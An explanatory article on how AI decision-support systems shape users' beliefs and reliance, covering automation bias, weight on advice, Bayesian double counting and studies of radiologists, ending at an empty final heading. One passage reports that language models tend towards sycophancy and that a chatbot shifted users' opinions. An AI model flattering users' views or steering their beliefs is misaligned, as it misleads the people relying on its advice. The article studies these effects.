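# How AI decision-support systems shape the beliefs, choices and responsibility of their human users

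## What decision-support systems do and the ways users can respond

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Factories use these systems to forecast sales and plan production, hospitals use them to flag signs of disease, and armed forces use them to find and rank possible targets. The user is the person who receives the output and makes or approves the decision. Users can accept the advice, change it or ignore it, and may later have to answer for the result. The good or harm a system does therefore depends on both the quality of its advice and what users do with it.

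Early systems applied rules that experts had written down. ONCOCIN, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, advised doctors on treating cancer patients. Radovan, in *Interactions between AI decision support systems and human JDM*, compares it to a digital version of a paper form, with suggestions already filled in. Many current systems instead use machine learning, in which engineers fit a statistical model to a large set of past cases. Such models often predict better than the old rules, but how they reach their outputs is harder to inspect.

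Decision support differs from full automation in that a person must approve an action before the computer carries it out. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a complete set of possible actions at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and one suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and from level 7 upward it acts without asking. Levels 2 to 5 are decision support. Level 6 is borderline, since a distracted user who does nothing has in effect agreed. The scale omits software that only supplies information, such as a search tool for patient records, though that is also decision support.

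The same machine can work as a decision-support system or as an autonomous weapon. In the manual mode of the US Patriot missile system, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the target independently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, use the Patriot to argue that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which kind of system it is. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

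### From data to decision

In an invented but ordinary case, a planner at a dairy has to decide on Thursday how many cases of yoghurt the plant will make next week. The decision-support system starts with data on past orders, current stock, prices, and the calendar of holidays and promotions. Somebody chose which data to collect, and the data don't include a promotion that a supermarket agreed to by telephone the day before.

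The model then computes an output. It forecasts demand of 10,400 cases, adds a safety margin of 500, subtracts the 1,900 already in the warehouse and arrives at 9,000. The interface shows this number, perhaps beside an "accept" button. Accepting takes one click, while changing the number may mean typing a new one and giving a reason. The planner, who has heard about the promotion, enters 11,000. This is an override, a user's decision to replace or change the system's recommendation.

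Some of the outcome may return to the system a week later as new data, but even here the feedback is imperfect. If the planner had accepted 9,000, the dairy would have had 10,900 cases to sell. If customers had wanted 12,000, the sales record would still have shown 10,900, and unless someone logged the unfilled orders, the next forecast would have started from a figure that was too low.

When a radiologist reads a mammogram, the software analyses the image, marks a suspicious area and attaches a score, and the radiologist decides whether to call the patient back for further tests. That decision also determines how much anyone learns about whether the software's advice was right. If the patient returns, a biopsy may show within weeks whether the area is cancerous. If not, a missed cancer may be found years later, or at another hospital, and perhaps nobody will connect it with the original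 reading.

An officer reviewing a possible target gets even less feedback. Blanchard and Bruun describe military software that nominates people as targets because data on their daily movements and behaviour resemble data on other suspects. The officer compares the nomination with other intelligence and approves or rejects it. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* includes this final human decision in its definition of such systems. Designers, though, may have fixed the general types of target the software looks for long before the officer decides. After an attack, an assessment may show that a building has collapsed but not who was inside, and an officer who rejects a nomination may never find out clearly whether that was right. The officer may therefore have very little to learn from, unlike a planner who can compare advice with results every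 week.

### How much the output leaves to the user

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish between systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what will happen and systems that recommend an action, and note that one system may do several of these. A finer division shows how the user's share of the work shrinks as the software does more. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether a patient needs a biopsy. If the software only retrieves facts, such as earlier scans and the relevant guideline, the doctor still has to judge which facts matter, combine them and choose. If it summarizes the record, it does part of this work by selecting which facts to show, and anything it omits will not affect the decision unless the doctor opens the full record.

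A system that reports a probability has already combined the evidence, but the doctor still has to decide what probability is high enough to act on. If missing a cancer is twenty times as bad as ordering a needless biopsy, then a biopsy is the better choice whenever the probability of cancer, p, is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, because that is when 20p > 1 − p. Software that displays only "biopsy recommended" has a threshold like this built in. Its designer has then decided how much worse one error is than the other in place of the doctor, who may not know it.

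When software ranks options, the user still chooses, but the software sets the order, and the user may not consider options near the bottom. In targeting, Blanchard and Bruun point out that software that prioritises targets affects which ones the user sees and concentrates on. When software gives a single recommendation, the user can either accept it or reject it and work out an alternative.

Decision-support systems are often meant to leave less to the user. Intelligence staff cannot read everything that sensors collect, and software that filters it can free them for harder thinking. But the user also has less material with which to notice a mistake. The user's ability to check the advice also matters in US medical regulation. The law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, it supports a professional's judgement and lets the professional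 independently review the basis for its advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), accepts lists of treatment options, including prioritised ones. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the software could previously offer only a list. The FDA now also tolerates a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

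The radiologist's software gets no such exemption, because programs that analyse medical images remain devices whatever form their output takes. Urgency also matters. The FDA would not enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from a few standard measurements, but it would if the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the advice.

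### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Reliance means following the system's advice in a given case. Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can follow or reject it, which gives four possible results.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: the radiologist recalls a patient whom the software correctly flagged | Under-reliance: the radiologist dismisses a correct flag |
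| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the radiologist clears a patient whose cancer the software missed | Appropriate reliance: the radiologist finds the cancer despite the software's all-clear |

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) defines these terms in the same way. Appropriate reliance covers two cells because it means telling good advice from bad and acting on the difference. Two psychological tendencies push users towards the other two cells: automation bias, which is giving automated output too much weight, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms the alternative.

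Organisations often record a simpler measure called adherence, the share of recommendations that users carry out unchanged, but it can be badly misleading. For example, three radiologists might each read 200 scans with software that gives a yes-or-no answer, which is right on 160 scans and wrong on 40.

| | Right advice followed (of 160) | Wrong advice followed (of 40) | Adherence | Correct decisions (of 200) |
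|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 150 | 30 | 90% | 160 |
| Radiologist B | 160 | 20 | 90% | 180 |
| Radiologist C | 160 | 40 | 100% | 160 |

A and B have the same adherence, yet B makes 20 more correct decisions. C accepts every recommendation and does exactly as well as the software alone. A does no better than C, because A's ten needless rejections cancel out the ten errors A caught. If a manager pushed all three towards 100% adherence, B would perform worse.

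The four cells fit yes-or-no decisions best. The planner's advice can be wrong by a little or a lot. If the ideal quantity turns out to be 9,600 cases, the recommended 9,000 was 600 too low and the override to 11,000 was 1,400 too high, so the useful comparison is between the sizes of the errors. Probabilities are also hard to classify as right or wrong. A system that gives a patient a 10% chance of cancer has not made a mistake if that patient turns out to have it. One can only check such advice over many patients, by seeing whether about a tenth of those given that estimate had the disease.

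Researchers also disagree about what counts as following advice. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice. But a radiologist who would have cleared the patient anyway agrees with the software without relying on it. Some studies therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, ask again, and count how often people switch. Eckhardt and colleagues explain that over-reliance then means only switching from a correct answer to an incorrect one after bad advice. If a radiologist misses a tumour before seeing the advice and the software misses it too, the case counts as over-reliance under the first method but not the second. The second method isolates the effect of the advice better, but it requires a written first answer, which ordinary work often does not produce.

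### Why trust and reliance need separate measures

Asking users how much they trust a system is not enough to establish whether they will rely on it. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that an automated system or another person will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Trust can lead a user to form an intention to rely on a system, but circumstances can block or redirect that intention. An operator who trusts an automated aid may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

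People can also rely on a system they distrust. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge using COMPAS, a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge may distrust it after a bad experience but still base a sentence on it, either because there is no alternative or to hand over some of the responsibility. The judge would report low trust in a questionnaire even though the court file showed high reliance. Researchers cannot infer the judge's attitude from the file, just as they cannot tell from a log of clicks whether a planner believes the forecast or is too busy to question it.

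Neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because that also depends on whether the advice was right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and they argue that trust scores cannot replace such measurements. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the evidence about how experienced doctors, planners or officers behave is less developed than the methods for measuring appropriate reliance.

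### From automation to language models

The terms for describing how people rely on decision-support systems come from research on older machines, such as autopilots and alarms. In 1997 the researchers Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly, and disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

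False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal checks. In 100,000 checks, it will sound 99 times for real faults and 999 times when there is no fault, so about 91% of its alarms are false. An operator who stops responding to it is making an understandable mistake, and better training alone would not fix the alarm.

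The fourth term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a task without regard for how this affects human performance. The operator is left with whatever work the machine does not do, which may lead to misuse or disuse. Abuse has no cell in the table of right and wrong advice because the fault lies in how designers and managers arranged the work before the user saw any advice.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit this scheme less neatly. Older systems usually answered one kind of question with a number, a label or a ranking, whereas a language model answers almost any question in fluent prose. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this complicates the study of over-reliance. An answer can be partly correct, so a user who accepts ten statements, nine of them true, has both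 relied appropriately and over-relied. Confident wording can hide invented content, as when lawyers submitted a court brief containing six citations to cases that did not exist. Questions about careers or relationships may have no agreed right answer against which to judge the advice.

In conversation, the user's stated views can also shape the advice, because language models tend towards sycophancy, favouring answers that match those views. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis before asking for an opinion may get the same diagnosis back, and the agreement is then weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. Chatbots can also influence what users believe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested.

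## How a recommendation changes what the user believes

Advice can change a user's belief without changing the decision. A doctor might put a patient's chance of cancer at 30% and plan a biopsy, then raise the estimate to 70% after seeing the software's output and order the same biopsy. This change doesn't show up in records of decisions, but researchers can detect it by comparing people's estimates from before and after they see the advice.

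### Measuring how far advice moves an estimate

Researchers call this set-up a judge-advisor system, with the user as the judge and a person or a computer as the advisor. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had users give a first answer before seeing the advice, and four showed the advice together with the case (some did both).

When the estimates are numbers, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

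weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a planner expects to sell 100 units, the system forecasts 140 and the planner settles on 112. The planner has moved 12 of the 40 units toward the forecast, so the weight given to the advice is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the planner ignores the advice and 1 if the planner adopts it. The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the system had forecast 101 and the planner had settled on 103, the weight would be 3, and if the forecast had matched the first estimate, the weight would be undefined. The measure also doesn't capture any confidence the planner gains when the system agrees.

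Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the two forecasts are. Suppose the planner's errors have a standard deviation of 20 units and the system's 10, neither forecast is consistently too high or too low, and their errors are uncorrelated. The weight on the system's forecast that minimises the expected squared error is then 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. At that weight, the combined forecast has a typical error of about 9 units, lower than either forecast alone. At a weight of 0.3, the typical error is about 14 units, so the planner would do better to use the system's forecast alone.

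The best weight to put on the system's forecast changes if the planner and the system tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both extrapolate from the same sales history. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises from 0.8 to 1, because the planner's estimate no longer adds anything. It falls if the planner knows about a promotion that is missing from the data. A single low weight therefore doesn't prove algorithm aversion. Researchers can call it a mistake only if they know how accurate both sources are and how strongly their errors are correlated.

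### What agreement should do to a belief

For yes-or-no questions, Bayes' theorem specifies how far evidence should move a belief. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who have it and clears 90% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Of the 900 healthy patients, 90 also test positive. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 50% chance of having the disease.

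The same calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds that the patient is sick are 1 to 9. A positive result is nine times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one (90% versus 10%), so the odds become 9 to 9, or even.

Suppose the "test" was a doctor's own reading of an X-ray, which has already raised the doctor's estimate from 10% to 50%. Software with the same accuracy analyses the same image and also flags the patient. If the doctor treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by nine again, the estimate rises to 90%. That would be correct if the software's mistakes were unrelated to the doctor's. But if both reacted to the same shadow and would always agree, the software's flag adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

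Most real cases fall in between. If the software agrees with 95% of the doctor's correct flags and 50% of the doctor's false alarms, it is 1.9 times as likely to agree when the patient is sick as when the patient is healthy, and the doctor's estimate should rise to about 66%. To update correctly, the doctor needs to know how often the software repeats the doctor's own errors, which a published accuracy figure doesn't include.

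### How radiologists combined an algorithm's evidence with their own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how professionals handle this problem. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and drew chest X-rays from the records of 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists read each image in one of four conditions: alone, with an algorithm's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The algorithm, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image.

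For each possible medical condition, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some read every patient's case under all four experimental conditions, with readings of the same case at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier one. Others read 50 cases without the algorithm and then again with it. The researchers could then compare the same radiologist's beliefs about the same patient with and without the advice.

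The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Access to its predictions moved their probability estimates towards the algorithm's but did not improve their average performance. Access to the clinical history did improve it, which means the radiologists could use information the algorithm lacked. The predictions improved performance when the algorithm was very confident and worsened it when the algorithm was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were confident perform worse.

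To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the algorithm's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

A perfect Bayesian radiologist gives the algorithm's evidence a weight of b = 1 and their own a weight of d = 1, and counts only what the algorithm's evidence adds to what they have already seen. People can give the algorithm's evidence too little weight relative to their own (b below d), which the researchers call automation neglect, or too much, which they call automation bias. They can also treat the two sources as independent when they overlap. The model that best fitted the data combined automation neglect with a failure to allow for overlap.

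People can both underweight advice and double-count it, as the invented doctor from the last example shows. The doctor is at 50%, and the software's flag would multiply the odds by nine if it were independent evidence. A doctor who gives the flag half weight (b = 0.5, d = 1) multiplies the odds by three, the square root of nine, and reaches 75%. The right answer is 90% if the software is independent, so the doctor has moved too little, but it is 66% if the software overlaps with the doctor's reading as described above, in which case the doctor has moved too far.

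Underweighting the AI's advice could not alone have made the radiologists worse. Someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up nearer the truth, and the researchers show formally that advice would then always help. Double counting, however, can cause harm. It may also explain why the uncertain predictions were the harmful ones, since a middling score on an ambiguous image may mostly repeat the ambiguity that the radiologist has already noticed.

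The researchers do not determine whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the algorithm. Better information about where the algorithm errs would help in the second case but might not in the first. They calculate that, for now, most patients would be best served by either a radiologist or the algorithm deciding alone, and that many more would benefit from a radiologist using the algorithm if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

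"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The panel saw the clinical history as well as the X-ray, so some of the benefit of the history may come from giving the radiologists the same information as the panel. This doesn't affect the finding about the algorithm, and the results held when the researchers measured accuracy against standards built in other ways.

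### Seeing the advice before or after forming a view

Under Bayes' theorem, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the conclusion, because multiplying the odds by nine and then by two gives the same result as multiplying by two and then by nine. If people reach different conclusions when the advice comes first, they are not updating correctly.

A recommendation may change what the user believes through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one meets. In *Believing or doubting*, a review for the French data-protection authority CNIL, Barot (2024) warns that a recommendation can have this effect when it is shown before the user has decided. Barot discusses an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human, although humans had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice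 lower when it was labelled as an algorithm's, but the quality of their diagnoses depended on the quality of the advice, whatever the label. Barot suggests that the doctors may only have lacked the chance to form their own view first, rather than deferring to algorithms.

Early advice can also change what evidence the user collects. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in the journal *Radiology* that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the software wrongly indicated no cancer, radiologists looked at the images less, and the median share of cancers they detected fell from 71% to 39%. A radiologist may then double count by treating the software's reading and their own as two separate findings of no cancer, even though the software's advice made their own reading less thorough.

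The drawback of judging first is that users may then discount useful advice. According to Barot, advice that contradicts an existing opinion has less influence, though it still has some. Discounting it is sometimes sensible. If a planner has good reasons to expect about 100 units, a forecast of 900 probably reflects a data error. But users who discount advice merely because it conflicts with a first impression lose its benefit when they have the most to gain from it. Whether organisations should require users to answer first is a question of interface design.

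### Displayed confidence and the user's own

Users can reasonably let a score of 95% shift their beliefs further than a score of 60%, provided the system's scores are accurate. But advice can look confident for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *AI can mislead radiologists*, an AuntMinnieEurope article on a simulation study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, describes an algorithm's recommendation as an especially powerful signal when it looks confident, including when it is wrong.

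Software can make a recommendation without showing how uncertain it is. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested ADIS, a program that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Each underlined phrase has a probability that the interface doesn't show. The user can move a slider between strict and lenient, which may change the suggested diagnosis. A user who sees only one setting gets a definite answer and can't tell how close the case was.

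In the experiment, 21 clinicians and trainees each judged four real cases, two of them with ADIS. They were somewhat more confident with the program, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). They were no more accurate, scoring 57% with ADIS and 67% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Their confidence was high whether the program was right or wrong. If users are equally confident in both situations, they can't use their confidence to tell when the program is wrong. However, only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, which is too few to settle much.

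When a recommendation agrees with what a user already thinks, it should raise the user's confidence if it comes from a good independent source, but barely raise it if the source relies on the same evidence as the user. Users often can't tell whether the source is independent. Using a laboratory version of the COMPAS reoffending predictor, Green and colleagues found that participants could judge neither their own performance nor the algorithm's.

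People are also poor at noticing how much a system has influenced them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which 120 people estimated what share of the dots in a moving cloud were heading to the right, working in turn with an accurate, a biased and a noisy algorithm. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, but the biased one had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

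### Whether a system's bias outlasts its advice

The participants in the dot experiment gave each estimate before they saw the algorithm's answer, so they had learned from its earlier answers rather than copying the current one. A flawed system might therefore go on affecting its users after someone fixes or removes it.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used an invented disease to test whether people repeat an AI's errors. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells. Half had to call a sample positive if it had more dark cells, and the other half if it had more light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong only on the ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those without help misclassified an average of 0.69 of these ten samples, while those with the AI misclassified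 2.21, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (d = 0.59).

The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a phase in which nobody had help. While the AI was on, the people using it misclassified 35% of the critical samples, compared with 6% in the unassisted group. After it was switched off, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5%. Both groups also classified five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The group that had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of them in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.15 in the unassisted group (d = 0.37).

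In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, in different orders. Those who started with the AI made errors on 37% of the critical samples with it and 33% without it, a drop that was not statistically significant. Those who started alone went from 7% to 37% when they began using the AI, so practising the task unaided first did not reduce their errors with it.

Participants who followed the AI on the critical samples made a mistake, because they had a clear rule and could see evidence that contradicted the AI. The evenly split samples had no right answer, so it was not unreasonable for someone with nothing else to go on to call them positive after seeing the AI call similar samples positive. This tendency is still harmful in practice, because ambiguous cases are where a doctor would most want an opinion that the system had not already shaped.

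Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to start paying attention again after relying on labels, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The errors persisted in the third experiment and spread to the new samples, which favours learning. But in the second experiment, errors fell by about half when the AI was switched off, as one would expect if attention also played a part.

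The unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one, so these experiments show only that the bias can last for minutes. The participants also had no medical knowledge, and their decisions did not affect real patients.

The same laboratory has since repeated the result. In the last of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 243 people did a version of the task, and some first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

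| Group | Errors on critical samples, AI on | Errors afterwards, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The unwarned group again showed the bias after the AI's advice was removed. The warning made almost no difference while the advice was on screen. Afterwards, the warned group's errors did not differ significantly from those of people who had never had the AI, which the researchers take as evidence that the warning worked. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly either, which weakens that evidence. A similar warning did reduce errors overall in the second experiment.

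Knowing that a system errs is evidently not enough to keep users from being misled by it. In the first of the 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute gave one group no information about the AI's accuracy. That group estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still made more errors on the critical samples than any other group. Its members didn't know, or didn't check, which cases the AI got wrong.

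### From human bias to algorithm and back

Glickman and Sharot let a bias arise from human judgements instead of writing it into the system by hand, as Vicente and Matute had. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition algorithm on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

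Noise in the training data explains the jump in bias. If an algorithm learns from labels that are random except that 53% of them are "sad", the images don't help predict the label, so the algorithm does best by answering "sad" every time. When the researchers trained the algorithm on such labels, it did that. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same three-point bias toward "sad", its bias stayed at three points. Human answers were between random and accurate, with 63% correct.

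A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased algorithm, giving their own answer each time before seeing the algorithm's. They had classified 49.9% of arrays as "more sad" before using the algorithm. While using it, they classified an average of 56.3% that way in their first answers (d = 0.84), rising to 61.4% in the final block. Three further groups saw answers from either the algorithm or other people, with the source labelled correctly or incorrectly.

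| Source of the advice | Label participants saw | Changed their answer after disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Algorithm | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Humans | Algorithm | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Humans | Human | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label mainly affected whether people deferred to the advice on the spot. What they learned over time also depended on the content of the advice, and the algorithm's answers leaned in one direction more consistently than people's did. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from a source one believes to be superior can be rational, but this algorithm was hardly better than the people it had learned from. It was right on 66% of arrays, yet participants deferred to advice labelled as an algorithm's two or three times as often as to advice labelled as a person's.

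Learning from a system helps people when the system is accurate. In the dot task, the accurate algorithm reduced the average error of people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points (d = 0.32), while one that overstated the share of dots moving right by 25 points raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28). Both effects grew with practice in follow-up experiments where people used a single algorithm throughout.

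The researchers also tried a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, which produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* also reports that simulated AI amplified existing stereotypes in several samples of English-speaking adults.

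The face experiment covered only one cycle of the loop, from people to an algorithm to other people, and Glickman and Sharot say it is still unknown how long the induced bias lasts. The evidence from professionals is thin and mixed. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions unintentionally changed how they made decisions, apparently because they had worked out the model's criteria. In the X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists moved towards a prediction while they could see it, but not when they had seen it at least two weeks earlier. This suggests that the effect of advice on a particular patient fades, but it doesn't show whether radiologists who used a system with a consistent bias every day would come to share that bias.

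## Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy because software marked harmless tissue. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt, such as passing over a tumour because the software marked nothing.

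*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured how often readers of brain scans followed wrong advice from software. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without software for detecting aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). On some scans, the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it.

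AuntMinnie describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, in which radiologists found far fewer cancers when the software wrongly indicated none. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the study involved ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service and 60 examinations, which the researchers had chosen to include an unusually high number of software errors. Sánchez suggests that a missing alert may do as much harm as a false one. A false alarm in screening usually leads to further tests, which can correct the mistake, but a clinician who sees no alert may have no reason to look again.

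To show that wrong advice caused either kind of mistake, researchers need to know how the same or similar people handle the same cases without that advice. Several of the best-known experiments lack this comparison.

### Four possible causes

One explanation is divided attention. Software that marks suspicious areas draws the user's eyes to them, and the user may look less carefully at everything else. If so, people with advice would examine the evidence less and often make errors of omission. The eye-tracking results fit this explanation, since the radiologists looked at fewer points, and for less time, when the software had missed a cancer.

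Another reason is that checking takes time and effort. Suppose that software is wrong in 2% of cases, and that a careful check takes two minutes and catches half of the errors. A doctor who checks 100 cases spends 200 minutes and catches one error. If the software were wrong in 30% of cases, the same 200 minutes would catch 15. It can therefore be reasonable to skip the check when a system is reliable and its errors do little harm. If this explanation is right, people will follow wrong advice more often when checking is difficult and when they believe errors are rare. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research finding that users defer more as the output gets harder to verify independently, which supports the first prediction.

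People may also make more of these errors when they are short of time or doing several things at once. Van Zyl cites reviews that found automation bias to be more common under time pressure, but the experiments on clinicians provide little direct evidence. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave one group 45 seconds per case and another group no limit, but the groups also saw different cases, so the researchers did not attribute any difference between them to time. Clinicians in other experiments followed wrong advice with no patients waiting, which suggests that automation bias does not require a heavy workload, though a heavy workload may make it worse.

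Finally, users may believe that the system knows better than they do. This belief does not seem specific to machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, bad advice made doctors' diagnoses worse whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human. Sánchez concludes from a similar experiment that over-reliance reflects how clinicians take advice when they are uncertain, whatever its source.

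The label did matter when Glickman and Sharot had people judge faces. Participants deferred much more to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to advice labelled as a person's. The results may differ because someone judging whether a face looks sad has little reason to think a stranger would do better, whereas doctors are used to consulting colleagues who know more than they do.

The four causes can reinforce one another. For example, a busy doctor who thinks a system is almost always right has less reason and less time to check it.

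### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms each and assigned every one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps determine the patient's next steps. A program they believed was an AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for all of the first ten, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

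| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the program's suggestion was right, but the more experienced radiologists were more accurate when it was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the program when it suggested too high a category. On the researchers' measure of bias towards these suggestions, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said the team had expected wrong suggestions to influence less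 experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected highly experienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, but it had only five members.

In this experiment, the researchers simulated the AI's suggestions and chose how many would be wrong. Sánchez points out that the 30% error rate in the main set is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The readings also had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

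A lower error rate would reduce the total harm if radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment. If a program were wrong on 3% of mammograms and inexperienced readers were still 60 percentage points less accurate on those, their overall accuracy would be about 1.8 points lower than if the program were never wrong. But readers who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, and each error would then do more harm than in the experiment.

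The researchers also had no readings made without the program, a limitation they acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The drop from 80% to 20% compares mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones, and does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be harder than the rest, part of the gap would have existed even without the program.

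### Separating bad advice from hard cases

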